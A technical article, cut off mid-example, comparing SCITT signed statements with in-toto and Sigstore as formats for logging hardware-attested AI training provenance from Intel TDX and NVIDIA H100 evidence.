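# SCITT signed statements and in-toto with Sigstore as carriers of hardware-backed AI training provenance

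## Hardware evidence, signed claims and public logs

AI training provenance is the record of how a model was made: the data, code and settings used in a training run, the machine it ran on, and the file it produced. Developers normally write this record themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can partly address this. A TEE is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, and the chip can sign a report on the software that the TEE loaded. When a developer trains a model inside a TEE, part of the provenance record is backed by a chip maker's key as well as the developer's word.

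The chip's report is of little use on its own to someone who downloads the model a year later. Someone has to link it to a particular model file, sign the resulting claim in a format other software can read, and preferably enter it in a public log so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. Two sets of tools can do this. The first is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard defined in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The second combines in-toto, an open format for claims about software, with Sigstore, an open-source system for signing and logging such claims. Both were developed to secure ordinary software and were applied to training runs later.

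### What a TEE measures

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte string, and nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same string. Anyone who has a file, such as a model checkpoint, and a trustworthy copy of its hash can therefore check that the file is the right one.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) make a TEE out of a whole virtual machine (VM). The processor encrypts the VM's memory and isolates its registers, and a special module stands between the VM and its host, as the Linux kernel documentation, in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, explains. The module keeps the VM's measurements in registers. One of them, MRTD, holds a hash of the VM's initial contents, including its firmware. Four more, RTMR0 to RTMR3, take in further hashes while the VM boots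 and runs. Software in the VM cannot overwrite these four registers and can only extend them:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

The bars mean that the two strings are joined end to end. Each value depends on the one before, so changing any item or the order in which the items arrived would change the final value.

Convention partly determines what goes into the registers. Intel (2023) explains in the manual for its TDX quote libraries that the VM's firmware normally fills RTMR0 and RTMR1, while the operating system and the programs running on it fill RTMR2 and RTMR3. Phala, a company that hosts confidential VMs, uses RTMR3 for a hash of the configuration of the customer's container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Another builder might leave RTMR3 empty, in which case the registers would identify the firmware and perhaps the kernel, but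 not the training program.

### How the chips sign

Software in the VM asks the TDX module for a report. The module assembles the measurements, and the processor adds an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A separate isolated program on the host, the quoting enclave, checks that code and signs the report with its own attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote. A key unique to the processor certifies the attestation key, and a chain of certificates links the processor's key to Intel's root certificate. Anyone who trusts that root certificate can therefore check a quote without contacting the machine.

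The VM also includes 64 bytes of its choice in the request for a report, and these are placed in a field called REPORTDATA. Intel's manual suggests using a nonce (a random number that shows the quote is fresh), a public key, or the hash of a larger block of data. The signature covers the field, so nobody can change its contents later, although anybody can read them. Other TEEs work similarly. Intel's older SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP also accept up to 64 bytes, according to *Proposal to Carry Raw Report Data in TEEP Protocol messages*, a post on an IETF mailing list.

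Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training, produce their own attestation reports. NVIDIA leaves much of the mechanism undocumented, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its drivers (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). NVIDIA burns a secret key into each chip at manufacture. At boot, the chip derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. The report, which the chip signs with the attestation key, contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A verifier compares these hashes with a list of acceptable values fetched from NVIDIA.

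An H100 cannot form a TEE without a protected VM on the CPU. The VM holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the VM in effect breaks the GPU's protection too. In its guide to GPU attestation, Intel (2026) therefore recommends collecting evidence from both chips and calls GPU evidence alone an incomplete solution.

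### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's common vocabulary for attestation. The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises that evidence under a policy and issues an attestation result. The *relying party* acts on the result, for example by deciding whether to use a model. One organisation can hold several roles, and there are several defensible choices of verifier for a training run.

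Two supporting roles matter for training. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce honest evidence. A *reference value provider* publishes the measurements that a verifier should expect, as NVIDIA does for the H100's firmware. But the chip maker can't know the right hash for a developer's training container, so that value has to come from the developer or from someone who has examined and rebuilt the container.

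Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues also allow for composite devices, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts and passes it on. A VM that collects a GPU's report and sends it with its own quote fits this description.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

People who work on TEEs use "attestation" for the process in which hardware signs its measurements and somebody else checks them. People who work on software supply chains use the same word for a signed claim about software, such as a statement that a certain build service compiled a certain program, which need not involve special hardware. In-toto calls its signed claims "attestations", so "the model comes with an attestation" could mean that a chip signed something or that a person did.

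In the SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues quote a definition for each sense of "attestation". The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, concerns measurements that hardware stores. The one from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard, concerns issuing a statement that something fulfils specified requirements. They advise writers to qualify the word. Some uses are looser. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, extends the word to assurances about a model's performance or fairness.

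From here on, *hardware evidence* means a report signed with a chip's key. An *attestation result* is a verifier's signed verdict on that report. A *training claim* is a statement that a given model file came from given data, code and settings in a given environment. The word "attestation" appears on its own only in proper names and fixed terms.

### Four layers

Much of the confusion about hardware-backed provenance comes from treating four separate things as one.

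| Layer | Contents | With SCITT | With in-toto and Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware evidence | Measurements and user data, under a chip's signature | The same TDX quote and GPU report | The same TDX quote and GPU report |
| Training claim | Which data, code and settings produced which model file | Any payload with a declared media type | An in-toto statement in JSON |
| Envelope | The claim, its metadata and a signature | COSE, a compact binary format | Usually DSSE, a JSON format |
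| Log | A public sequence of entries | A transparency service | Rekor, Sigstore's log |

Each signature uses a different key. Intel and NVIDIA certify the keys that sign hardware evidence. The training claim is unsigned data until it is put in an envelope, which whoever makes the claim signs. The log operator signs the state of the log.

Success at one layer therefore implies very little about the others. A correctly signed envelope can contain a false claim, and a log can store that claim permanently. A genuine TDX quote may have no connection with the model file published beside it. SCITT and in-toto with Sigstore differ in the lower three rows of the table, and choosing between them cannot fix weak evidence in the top row.

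### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A public log is only worth consulting if its operator cannot alter old entries unnoticed and a user can check one entry without downloading the rest. Most such logs use a Merkle tree for both purposes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root or tree head. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the root as a snapshot of every record in the log. A change to any entry changes the root. The operator signs each root and so cannot later deny having published it.

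In a log with eight entries, let h3 stand for the hash of entry 3, h12 for the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on. Someone who holds entry 3 and the signed root needs three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, to check that the entry is in the log.

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3, and combine it with h4 to get h34.
2. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
3. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compare it with the root that the operator signed.

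If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the operator signed. The three extra hashes are the inclusion proof, and at 32 bytes each they total 96 bytes.

An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. According to the manual of Quipu-Log, an audit-logging program, a proof for a million records takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The proof is small enough to be distributed with the model as a separate file, and its holder can check it without contacting the log.

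The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two. In the construction in Laurie's IETF draft, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the remainder, so seven entries split into four and three. The construction also adds a marker byte to the front of the data before each hash, with one value for entries and another for pairs of hashes. Without this byte, a cheat could pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as a log entry.

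An inclusion proof is relative to one root, so it cannot establish that the operator shows everybody the same root. Verifiers have to trust the operator for that.

### The running example

One small training run is enough to compare the two systems. A developer fine-tunes an existing model in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 attached. Cloud customers can rent this pair, and *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a report by the security firm CENSUS, evaluates it on Google Cloud. Larger jobs produce more evidence of the same kind, and Intel's verification service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request.

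1. The VM boots, and its firmware and kernel go into the measurement registers. Before starting the training container, the boot software extends RTMR3 with the container's hash.
2. A program in the container creates a signing key in the VM's protected memory, for this run only.
3. The VM asks the H100 for its report and checks it before sending the GPU any work.
4. The program hashes the dataset and the base model, fine-tunes, and hashes the output checkpoint. It writes a short file, the *run record*, with the hashes of the dataset, base model, container and checkpoint.
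5. The program hashes the run's public key and the run record with SHA-256, places the two results end to end, and asks for a TDX quote with those bytes in REPORTDATA.
6. The run's private key signs the training claim, which repeats the contents of the run record in whatever form the envelope requires. The program then erases the key.

Two SHA-256 hashes fill the 64 bytes exactly, leaving no room for a verifier's nonce. The program can instead write the nonce into the run record, so that the record's hash covers it. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result*, a lapsed IETF draft by Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues (2024), includes sample results from Intel's and Microsoft's verifiers that use only the first 32 bytes and leave zeros in the rest.

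The quote already fixes the run record, but including the key's hash as well lets the VM sign the envelope after the quote is made. This matters because builders will often want to put the quote inside the envelope, and a quote cannot contain the hash of an envelope that contains the quote. The VM can also sign COSE and DSSE versions of the same claim without another request to the hardware.

The GPU's report also needs a link to the run. Secret Network, a blockchain project with a confidential VM service, fills the VM's report data with the fingerprint of the VM's security certificate and the nonce from the GPU's report. The report data in the example has no room for this, but the run key exists before step 3, so the VM can give the key's hash to the H100 as its 32-byte nonce, and both reports then contain the same hash.

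### What the evidence supports

A relying party that has the checkpoint, the run record, the run's public key, the TDX quote and the H100 report, but no other information about the developer, can check both certificate chains and recompute the hashes. If everything matches, it can conclude that a VM with the stated measurements ran under TDX on a genuine Intel processor at a known patch level, and that software inside this VM submitted the hashes of this key and this run record. It can also conclude that its copy of the checkpoint is the file identified in the run record, and that a genuine H100 with firmware NVIDIA recognises answered a request containing the key's hash.

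The relying party does not yet know that the run record is true. The hardware includes the 64 bytes in the quote without checking what they mean, so a VM can get a quote over any bytes. A dishonest developer could start a VM from an image that allows an administrator to log in, copy in a checkpoint from another training run, write a record that names a respectable dataset, and request a quote. Every signature would be valid. Only the measurements would differ from those of an image without the login, and the relying party would notice only if it knew which values to expect.

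Training provenance is a harder use of TEEs than the usual one, in which a cloud customer controls a VM on a rented TDX machine and wants protection from the host. In training provenance, the person who controls the VM is the one whose claims need checking. The measured software therefore has to keep out its own operator as well as the host, and someone has to read that software to check whether it does.

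Intel's verification library checks the signatures and the patch level, but leaves the contents of the quote's body, including every measurement of the VM, to the verifier. Both sample results in the draft by Kostal and colleagues list the platform as up to date but have zeros in all four run-time registers. A real result with those values would provide no information about the kernel or the training program. Verifiers must also check the debug flag, because a host can read the private memory of a VM in debug mode.

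If the relying party knows the container and has verified that the code creates the key internally, hashes its inputs correctly and trains on nothing else, the inference is much stronger, because the run record is then the output of a known program in an environment that the host could not tamper with. Even so, the relying party still has to infer from the code in the VM that the H100 did the training at all. Intel's sample GPU result has fields for details such as the hardware model, secure boot, and the driver and firmware versions, but none identifies the program or the data that the GPU processed.

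Some limits remain however good the code is. A dataset's hash identifies the data only to people who have a copy, and it cannot show that the data were lawful to use or free of poisoned examples. An attestation quote from one run cannot show what the developer did in other runs, so a developer who fine-tunes a model ten times can publish the record of only one.

All of this assumes that the chips work as their makers intend. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP that require firmware and microcode updates. They also note that the threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. That exclusion is easier to accept when a large cloud company, rather than the developer, owns the machine.

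The quote also lacks a reliable owner identifier, because whoever creates the VM chooses the value, and it has no field for the time of signing. A signature on the envelope has to identify who is accountable for the claim, and the log can supply a date by which the claim existed.

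## The case for SCITT signed statements

Every SCITT signed statement names an issuer, who decides what the claim contains and is accountable for it. Every registered statement has a fixed place in a log. In RFC 9943, the SCITT architecture published by the IETF, Birkholz and colleagues liken registration to notarisation. The log's operator checks the signature and whether the statement meets a policy before recording it, but does not vouch for its truth.

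SCITT is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that record website certificates. Such logs cannot stop a certificate authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they make it hard to issue one in secret. SCITT applies the same method to statements about any artifact. Birkholz and colleagues expect it to make issuers accountable, because they cannot quietly alter or withdraw a registered statement, but do not expect it to prevent dishonesty. Suppose a developer registers a claim in March that it trained a model on a licensed dataset. If it registers a different dataset for the same model in September, after a publisher sues, both claims remain in the log under its name.

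### The envelope field by field

A signed statement is a COSE_Sign1 message, the single-signer form of COSE. It consists of a protected header, an unprotected header, a payload and a signature. The signature covers the protected header and the payload. Anyone can add or delete material in the unprotected header without invalidating the signature, so the header is a convenient place for data that arrives after signing.

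Each header is a set of numbered fields. Every signed statement's protected header must include field 15, which holds a set of CBOR Web Token (CWT) claims. CWT is a compact format for signed claims, and a public registry numbers the standard claims. SCITT requires claim 1 (the issuer) and claim 2 (the subject).

The issuer can be an organisation, a person or a device. When the protected header identifies a certificate, the issuer's name must meet the CWT rules for URIs, the type of identifier that includes web addresses. The name is in the signed part of the statement, so nobody can remove or replace it without invalidating the signature. A relying party should still trust the name only as far as it trusts the certificate behind it.

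The subject is an identifier that the issuer chooses for the artifact, and it groups statements about that artifact. If a developer and an auditor agree on a subject for a model, a relying party can collect the statements each of them registers about it. SCITT does not require the subject to be a hash. A developer who uses a product name can register corrections under it for years, but has to put the checkpoint's hash elsewhere in the statement to tie the claim to a file. If the subject were the hash, anyone with the file could look up its statements, but a retrained model would have a new hash and therefore a new subject.

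Most of the other fields help software read and verify the statement. Field 1 gives the signature algorithm. Field 3, the content type, gives the payload's media type, such as application/json. The formal definition makes this field optional, although Birkholz and colleagues write elsewhere in the document that statements must have a media type. The issuer identifies the signing key with a certificate chain (field 33), a certificate hash (field 34) or, if neither is included, a key identifier (field 4). SCITT has no method for finding a key from its identifier alone, so a certificate chain is the better choice for a model that strangers will check.

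The payload can be any string of bytes, or null if the issuer delivers it separately.

### The training run as a signed statement

In CBOR's readable notation, with comments between slashes and long values cut short, the training claim from the running example looks like this:

```
18([                                  / COSE_Sign1 /
  <<{                                 / protected header /
    1: -7,                            / algorithm: ES256 /
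    3: "application/vnd.example.run-record+json",
    15: {                             / CWT claims /
      1: "urn:example:lab",           / issuer /
      2: "urn:example:lab:demo-7"     / subject /
    },
    33: [h'3082…', h'3082…']          / certificate chain /
  }>>,
  {},                                 / unprotected header /
  '{"base_model": "sha256:5c1e…",
    "dataset":    "sha256:a90f…",
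    "container":  "sha256:07bd…",
    "checkpoint": "sha256:e3f2…"}',   / payload: the run record /
  h'9b04…'                            / signature by the run key /
])
```

The run key did not exist before the run, so no service or relying party can recognise it. The developer's own certificate authority therefore issues a certificate for the public key during training, and the program in the VM puts the certificate chain in field 33 before it signs. The certificate links the key to the developer, and the quote links the same key to the VM. A relying party who hashes the public key from the certificate should get the first 32 bytes of REPORTDATA.

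SCITT accepts any payload format, so the developer can use the run record itself as the payload, byte for byte. The payload's SHA-256 hash should equal the last 32 bytes of REPORTDATA in the evidence. The developer doesn't have to convert the record to another format or show that the conversion is faithful.

### Registration and receipts

The developer, or anyone else who has the statement, can submit it to a transparency service. Registration has five steps.

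1. The client authenticates to the service, by whatever method the operator has chosen.
2. The service verifies the run key's signature, confirms that the mandatory fields are present, and builds a certificate path from the run key to a root certificate that it accepts. It may also inspect the payload.
3. The service applies its registration policy. The policy may do no more than admit every authenticated submission, or it could go as far as testing hardware evidence.
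4. The service empties the unprotected header and adds the statement to its log.
5. The service issues a receipt, at once or later.

An operator can perform the last two steps on a batch of statements at once. The operator must also register the policy and the list of accepted roots in the same log, as signed statements, so an auditor can find the rules that were in force when the training claim arrived. That list is a practical hurdle for a small developer, because a service that does not accept the root the developer's certificate chains to cannot register the claim, however good the hardware evidence is.

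Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), define the receipt as another COSE_Sign1 message, this time with the service's signature. If the training claim were entry 17 in a log of 20 entries, counting from zero, its receipt would look like this:

```
18([
  <<{                                 / protected header /
    1: -7,                            / algorithm: ES256 /
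    4: h'51c0…',                      / the service's key /
    15: {
      1: "urn:example:log",           / issuer: the service /
      2: "urn:example:lab:demo-7"     / subject /
    },
    395: 1                            / SHA-256 Merkle tree /
  }>>,
  {396: {-1: [<<[
    20, 17,                           / log size, entry number /
    [h'd41a…', h'7be9…', h'0c63…']    / inclusion proof /
  ]>>]}},
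  null,                               / payload: the root, left out /
  h'e8f7…'                            / signature by the service /
])
```

The tree splits the log's 20 entries into branches of 16 and 4. Entry 17 is in the smaller branch, so it needs only three hashes, while entries in the larger branch need five. A relying party checks the receipt as follows.

1. Empty the statement's unprotected header and hash the result, to get the hash of entry 17.
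2. Combine this with the hash of entry 16, then with the joint hash of entries 18 and 19, and then with the joint hash of entries 0 to 15. The result is the root.
3. Insert the root into the receipt as its payload, and check the service's signature.

Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt so that software has to recompute it from the statement. If the receipt included the root, poorly written software might verify the root's signature without checking whether the statement belongs in that tree.

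The client then places the receipt in field 394 of the statement's unprotected header, which turns the signed statement into a transparent statement. The run key's signature remains valid because it doesn't cover that header. The developer can send the same statement to a second service and add that service's receipt beside the first. A model's statement might carry one receipt from a cloud company's log and another from a regulator's, and a relying party would need to trust only one of the two logs.

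### Checking a receipt offline

The relying party can do all of this checking offline if it already has the service's public key. That suits model files, which people copy between mirrors, keep for years and load on isolated machines. The receipt is still evidence that the service verified the signature at registration, even if the run key's certificate has since expired or the developer has gone out of business.

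Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to check a single receipt without verifying the issuer's signature. This saves little work when the claim is hardware-backed, because the relying party still has to open the certificate and compare its key with the quote.

Offline checking can miss corrections, though. Issuers correct a claim by registering a new statement with the same issuer and subject, and someone who holds only the old transparent statement will not learn of the change. Receipts also don't have to include the date the service added the statement to the log. The service records that date, but a developer who may have to prove that a claim existed before a certain day should choose a service that puts a timestamp in its receipts.

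### Where the hardware evidence can go

The signed statement above contains no hardware evidence. The developer can add it in several places, because the VM obtains the quote before it signs the envelope.

| Place for the quote and GPU report | Does the run key's signature cover it? | Does the log entry include it? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload, with the run record | Yes | Yes | The payload is no longer the bare run record |
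| Protected header, among the CWT claims | Yes | Yes | Software that does not know the claim will ignore it |
| Unprotected header | No | No | The service removes it at registration |
| A second signed statement on the same subject | Yes, if the run key signs that one too | Yes, as a separate entry | Relying parties have to find both statements |
| A separate file, with its hash in the protected header | Only the hash | Only the hash | Someone has to keep the file available |

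A developer can add evidence to the unprotected header at any time without signing again, and a service may read that evidence when deciding whether to register the statement. But the service must then empty the header, so an auditor who later reads the log will find a training claim with no evidence attached. If a relying party gets the file directly from the developer, the quote may still be in the header. REPORTDATA ties the quote to the run key and the run record, so a quote from another run would not pass. However, anyone who handles the file on the way can delete the evidence, and every signature will still verify.

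A service that relies on evidence in this header must also make that evidence available another way. Birkholz and colleagues require operators to give auditors enough information to repeat the registration checks.

For the protected header, the IETF has a suitable container. Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)*, define a common wrapper for the messages that attesters, verifiers and relying parties exchange. Each wrapped item has a media type, the original bytes and an optional number that marks it as evidence, an attestation result or another kind of message. Several items can go into one collection, and the wrapper has its own CWT claim, number 299. SCITT allows further claims beside the issuer and subject, so the developer could add this to field 15:

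```
299: {
  "cpu": ["application/vnd.example.tdx-quote",  h'…', 4],
  "gpu": ["application/vnd.example.gpu-report", h'…', 4]
}
```

The 4 marks each item as evidence, and the media types are placeholders. The wrapper provides no security of its own. Birkholz and colleagues require whoever assembles evidence about one machine to bind the items together cryptographically, since otherwise an attacker could replace a compromised GPU's report with one from a healthy GPU. One method they accept is a shared nonce. The running example already uses the hash of the run key as that nonce, and the run key also signs the whole collection. This binding still depends on the code in the VM sending the nonce to the GPU it actually uses.

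The SCITT architecture does not mention claim 299, so a developer who takes this approach should first check whether the chosen service accepts such a large header.

A second signed statement avoids that problem and keeps the training claim small. Its payload would be the same collection, and its subject would match the training claim's. An independent verifier could also appraise the quote and register the attestation result under the same subject, with itself as the issuer. The relying party would then have one statement from the developer about the training and another from the verifier about the machine.

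### Large and private records

A run record with four hashes is small enough to send anywhere. A full account of a training run, with every data file, setting and intermediate checkpoint, may be too large for a service to accept or too revealing for the developer to share. COSE lets the issuer detach the payload by replacing it with null and delivering the bytes separately. The signature still covers those bytes, so nobody can verify the signature without them. Since a transparency service has to verify every signature, the developer must still give the service the full record.

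The hash envelope removes this difficulty. Steele, Lasker and Birkholz, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (RFC 9995), define a COSE message whose payload is the hash of a record. The signature covers the hash, and a service can verify it without ever seeing the record. Three new fields in the protected header describe what the issuer hashed:

```
258: -16,                             / payload is a SHA-256 hash /
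259: "application/vnd.example.run-record+json",
260: "…/demo-7/run-record.json"       / where to find the record /
```

Only field 258, the hash algorithm, is mandatory. Field 259 gives the media type of the original record, and field 260 is a hint about where to fetch it. Field 3, the ordinary content type, must not appear, because a reader could easily confuse the format of the record with that of the hash.

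The hash envelope suits the running example well because its payload would be the SHA-256 hash of the run record, the same 32 bytes that the VM has already placed in the second half of REPORTDATA. A service or relying party could confirm that the signed claim and the quote concern the same record without reading the record.

But if the developer loses or withholds the record, the hash in the log proves only that the developer claimed something, not what it claimed. Some services may also reject hash envelopes. Birkholz and colleagues describe signing a hash in place of a large or sensitive payload, but they do not cite RFC 9995, and an operator whose policy requires field 3 would have to reject a hash envelope.

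### Formats shared with hardware attestation

Many relying parties will want an attestation result as well as raw evidence, and whoever produces that result needs reference values. The IETF's formats for attestation results and reference values have much in common with SCITT's formats.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines a token that can hold either evidence or an attestation result. An EAT can be a CWT, in which case COSE protects it and its claims come from the same registry as SCITT's issuer and subject claims. Standard claims cover a nonce, a device's debug status and its measurements. A verifier can also report whether the comparison of each measurement with its reference value succeeded, failed or did not run, or whether the measurement was absent. In the running example, a token might report success for the VM's firmware and the container's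 hash, and describe the H100 in a submodule with its own claims.

The corresponding format for reference values is CoRIM, which is still a draft (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, 2026). An auditor who has rebuilt the training container could publish its expected hash in a signed CoRIM and register that as a SCITT statement about the container.

The main benefit is having less code to write and fewer places for security bugs, because one CBOR parser and one COSE library can handle the training claim, the receipt, the verifier's token and the auditor's manifest. Birkholz co-wrote the SCITT architecture, the receipt and hash envelope standards, the message wrapper and CoRIM, which helps explain why they fit together.

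The evidence itself does not use the shared formats. A TDX quote and an H100 report have their makers' own binary layouts, so appraising them requires software for those layouts, whichever envelope the developer picks. That may change for GPUs, since an IETF draft would define an EAT profile for evidence about devices assigned to a confidential VM. EAT also has a complete JSON form, so a verifier's token can go into a JSON envelope just as easily. CoRIM was still in working group last call in November 2026, at revision 12. The shared formats make SCITT convenient for people who already work with CBOR, but they do not let it carry anything other envelopes can't.

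### Any payload, and the question of meaning

Birkholz and colleagues call their approach content-agnostic. A transparency service can treat the payload as opaque, and the issuer may even encrypt it. Their examples of suitable formats include SPDX and CycloneDX, which list software components, and in-toto itself.

This flexibility is useful for AI training because nobody has settled what a training record should contain. A developer can change the format of its run records next year and keep the same envelope, certificates and log. A law firm could also register the result of a licence review of the dataset, and an evaluation laboratory could register its test scores. If these statements used the model's subject, a relying party could find them alongside the training claim and verify all the signatures with the same software.

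Because SCITT is neutral about content, it also leaves the meaning of a training claim undefined. Two developers can both write "dataset" in a run record when one means all the data the model was trained on and the other means only the fine-tuning data. A transparency service would register both claims, and a relying party's software would verify both without detecting the difference.

The SCITT architecture treats this work as outside its scope. It describes accounting for every type of statement about digital products as probably infeasible, so it concentrates on making statements authentic and visible. The choice of which statements to admit is left to profiles, documents that narrow a general standard for a particular use. A profile can also define what the fields in a payload mean, and a service's policy can require additional header fields.

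Some people have begun to write such profiles for AI. Dawkins (2026) defines three statement types for the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, one of which is proof that a human reviewed an AI-generated text. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) defines claims for recording that an AI system refused a request. Neither covers training, and both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which it does not endorse.

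A closer match is *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual draft that was due to expire in August 2026. It has claims for the hash of a model's weights, an identifier of the training data, and epsilon, the usual measure of how strongly training protected the privacy of individual records. However, these claims describe an agent already in use, and the draft has none for the training code or its settings. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a system outside SCITT, with JSON records in which a Merkle root covers the hash of every training document.

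The drafts identify datasets in different ways. Messous and colleagues use a text label, Sharif uses a Merkle root, and the run record in the running example has a single hash. Software that read all three could not tell whether they referred to the same data.

The design argument for leaving a training vocabulary out of SCITT is convincing, because developers would probably soon have outgrown any vocabulary fixed in 2026. But a developer who has to publish a training claim now gets only an envelope and a log from SCITT, and has to write the vocabulary or borrow one from another system.

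### An open standard with no central log

SCITT is on the IETF's standards track, so its specification reflects the consensus of an open standards body, and no single company can change it. Anyone can write a compatible service or verifier from the published documents. A regulator or large customer can also require compliance with an RFC more comfortably than the use of one supplier's product.

SCITT also does not require everyone to trust one log. Birkholz and colleagues expect different organisations to run independent services with their own policies, and leave relying parties to decide which services and issuers to trust. An AI developer may refuse to disclose its training runs to a log that a competitor operates, and a defence customer may need a log inside its own network. Whatever technology the operator picks, the log must be append-only, show everyone with access the same sequence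 of statements, and contain enough information for an authorised auditor to check each registration.

Multiple logs make it harder to know that a search is complete. A developer could register one claim about a model in one log and a contradictory claim in another, and a relying party who checked only one log would miss the contradiction. Verification software may also have to support more than one log structure, and Steele and colleagues warn implementers not to expect interoperability between them. Their registry began with a single structure, the SHA-256 Merkle tree in the example above, and the same code can check proofs from every service that uses it. An operator who prefers another structure has to register it and then persuade the makers of verification software to support it.

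Developers can also keep a claim out of every log. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. If enough customers followed that advice, a developer who wanted them to believe a training claim would have to register it. The advice does not help with training runs the developer never mentions.

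## The case for in-toto statements with Sigstore

In-toto specifies much of what SCITT leaves to the issuer. Every in-toto statement identifies its artifacts by hash and includes the type of claim being made about them, and the best-known type already has fields for a build's inputs, output and builder. Sigstore adds a free certificate authority, a public log and client software. Supporters of the combination mainly argue that a company that already checks in-toto statements for its ordinary software can apply many of the same checks to a model.

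### The statement

The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a JSON object with four fields. `_type` gives the version of the format. `subject` lists the artifacts, each with one or more hashes and an optional name. `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` holds the claim itself, structured according to that type.

In-toto matches statements to files by hash alone. Someone who finds a checkpoint on a mirror, under an unfamiliar name, can hash it and look for statements with that hash as their subject. A SCITT issuer may also use a hash as the subject, but could equally use a product name. But any change to the file breaks the hash match. If a mirror converts the checkpoint to a smaller number format, the converted file has a new hash and needs its own statement.

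An in-toto subject can have hashes from several algorithms, and a match on any one counts as a match. Relying parties should therefore decide in advance which algorithms they accept. Otherwise, an attacker could exploit a weak one.

Large checkpoints usually consist of many files. A statement can list each file as a subject, but software does not always read the whole list. For example, when Sigstore's Rust client checks the signature on a container, it uses the first subject and prints a warning about the rest. It is safer to list the hash of every file in a manifest and make the manifest the subject. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project, which also puts in-toto statements into Sigstore bundles, does much the same, using one subject hash to cover a list of hashes for all the model's files.

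### The bytes that DSSE signs

A DSSE envelope has a payload, a payload type and a list of signatures. The signer does not sign the envelope's JSON. It signs a string that it builds from the type and the payload, with the length of each in bytes in front. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) calls this the pre-authentication encoding. For an in-toto statement of 1,874 bytes, the string would begin like this:

```
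DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1874 {"_type":"…
```

The lengths stop an attacker from moving the boundary between type and payload. Signing the type stops anyone from relabelling a statement as another kind of document. *DSSE Protocol* advises against a generic type such as application/json, because two programs could both parse the JSON but interpret it differently.

The same JSON object can be written with different spacing or field order, so some signature schemes convert it to a standard form before signing. DSSE avoids that step by signing the payload's exact bytes. The verifier must then pass those bytes to the software that acts on the claim, because if that software parsed the envelope again, it might get a payload that nobody had verified.

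DSSE signs very little metadata compared with COSE. It has no signed header for an issuer or a subject. The subject is inside the statement, and the signer's identity comes from a certificate outside the envelope. The signature doesn't cover DSSE's optional key identifier, so verifiers may use it only as a hint. Several people can sign one DSSE payload, and a verifier can require signatures from, say, two of three trusted keys. But a Sigstore bundle allows only one signature, so a developer and an auditor would need two bundles to both sign.

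### A certificate for the run key

The training program in the running example needs a certificate that ties the run key to somebody. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how Fulcio issues one.

1. The program obtains an identity token. This is a signed message in which a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub vouches for an account or an automated job, using a protocol called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
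2. The program sends Fulcio the token, the run's public key, and a signature over the account name in the token. The signature proves that the program holds the private key.
3. Fulcio downloads the provider's keys, verifies the token, and then checks the signature.
4. Fulcio prepares a certificate with the public key, the identity from the token and the name of the provider.
5. Fulcio submits a preliminary copy to a Certificate Transparency log. The log returns a signed promise to include it, which Fulcio embeds in the finished certificate.

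The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A training run may take days, so the program should request the certificate once it has hashed the checkpoint and is ready to sign. Because the certificate is so short-lived, nobody has to guard a signing key for years. This suits the running example, where the program erases the run key after signing anyway.

### The log entry and the bundle

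Once the run key has signed the statement, the client sends Rekor an entry with the signature, the certificate and a hash of the signed bytes. Rekor adds the entry to its Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof. The client saves everything in one file, the Sigstore bundle, shown here with most values cut:

```
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
  "verificationMaterial": {
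    "certificate": { … },
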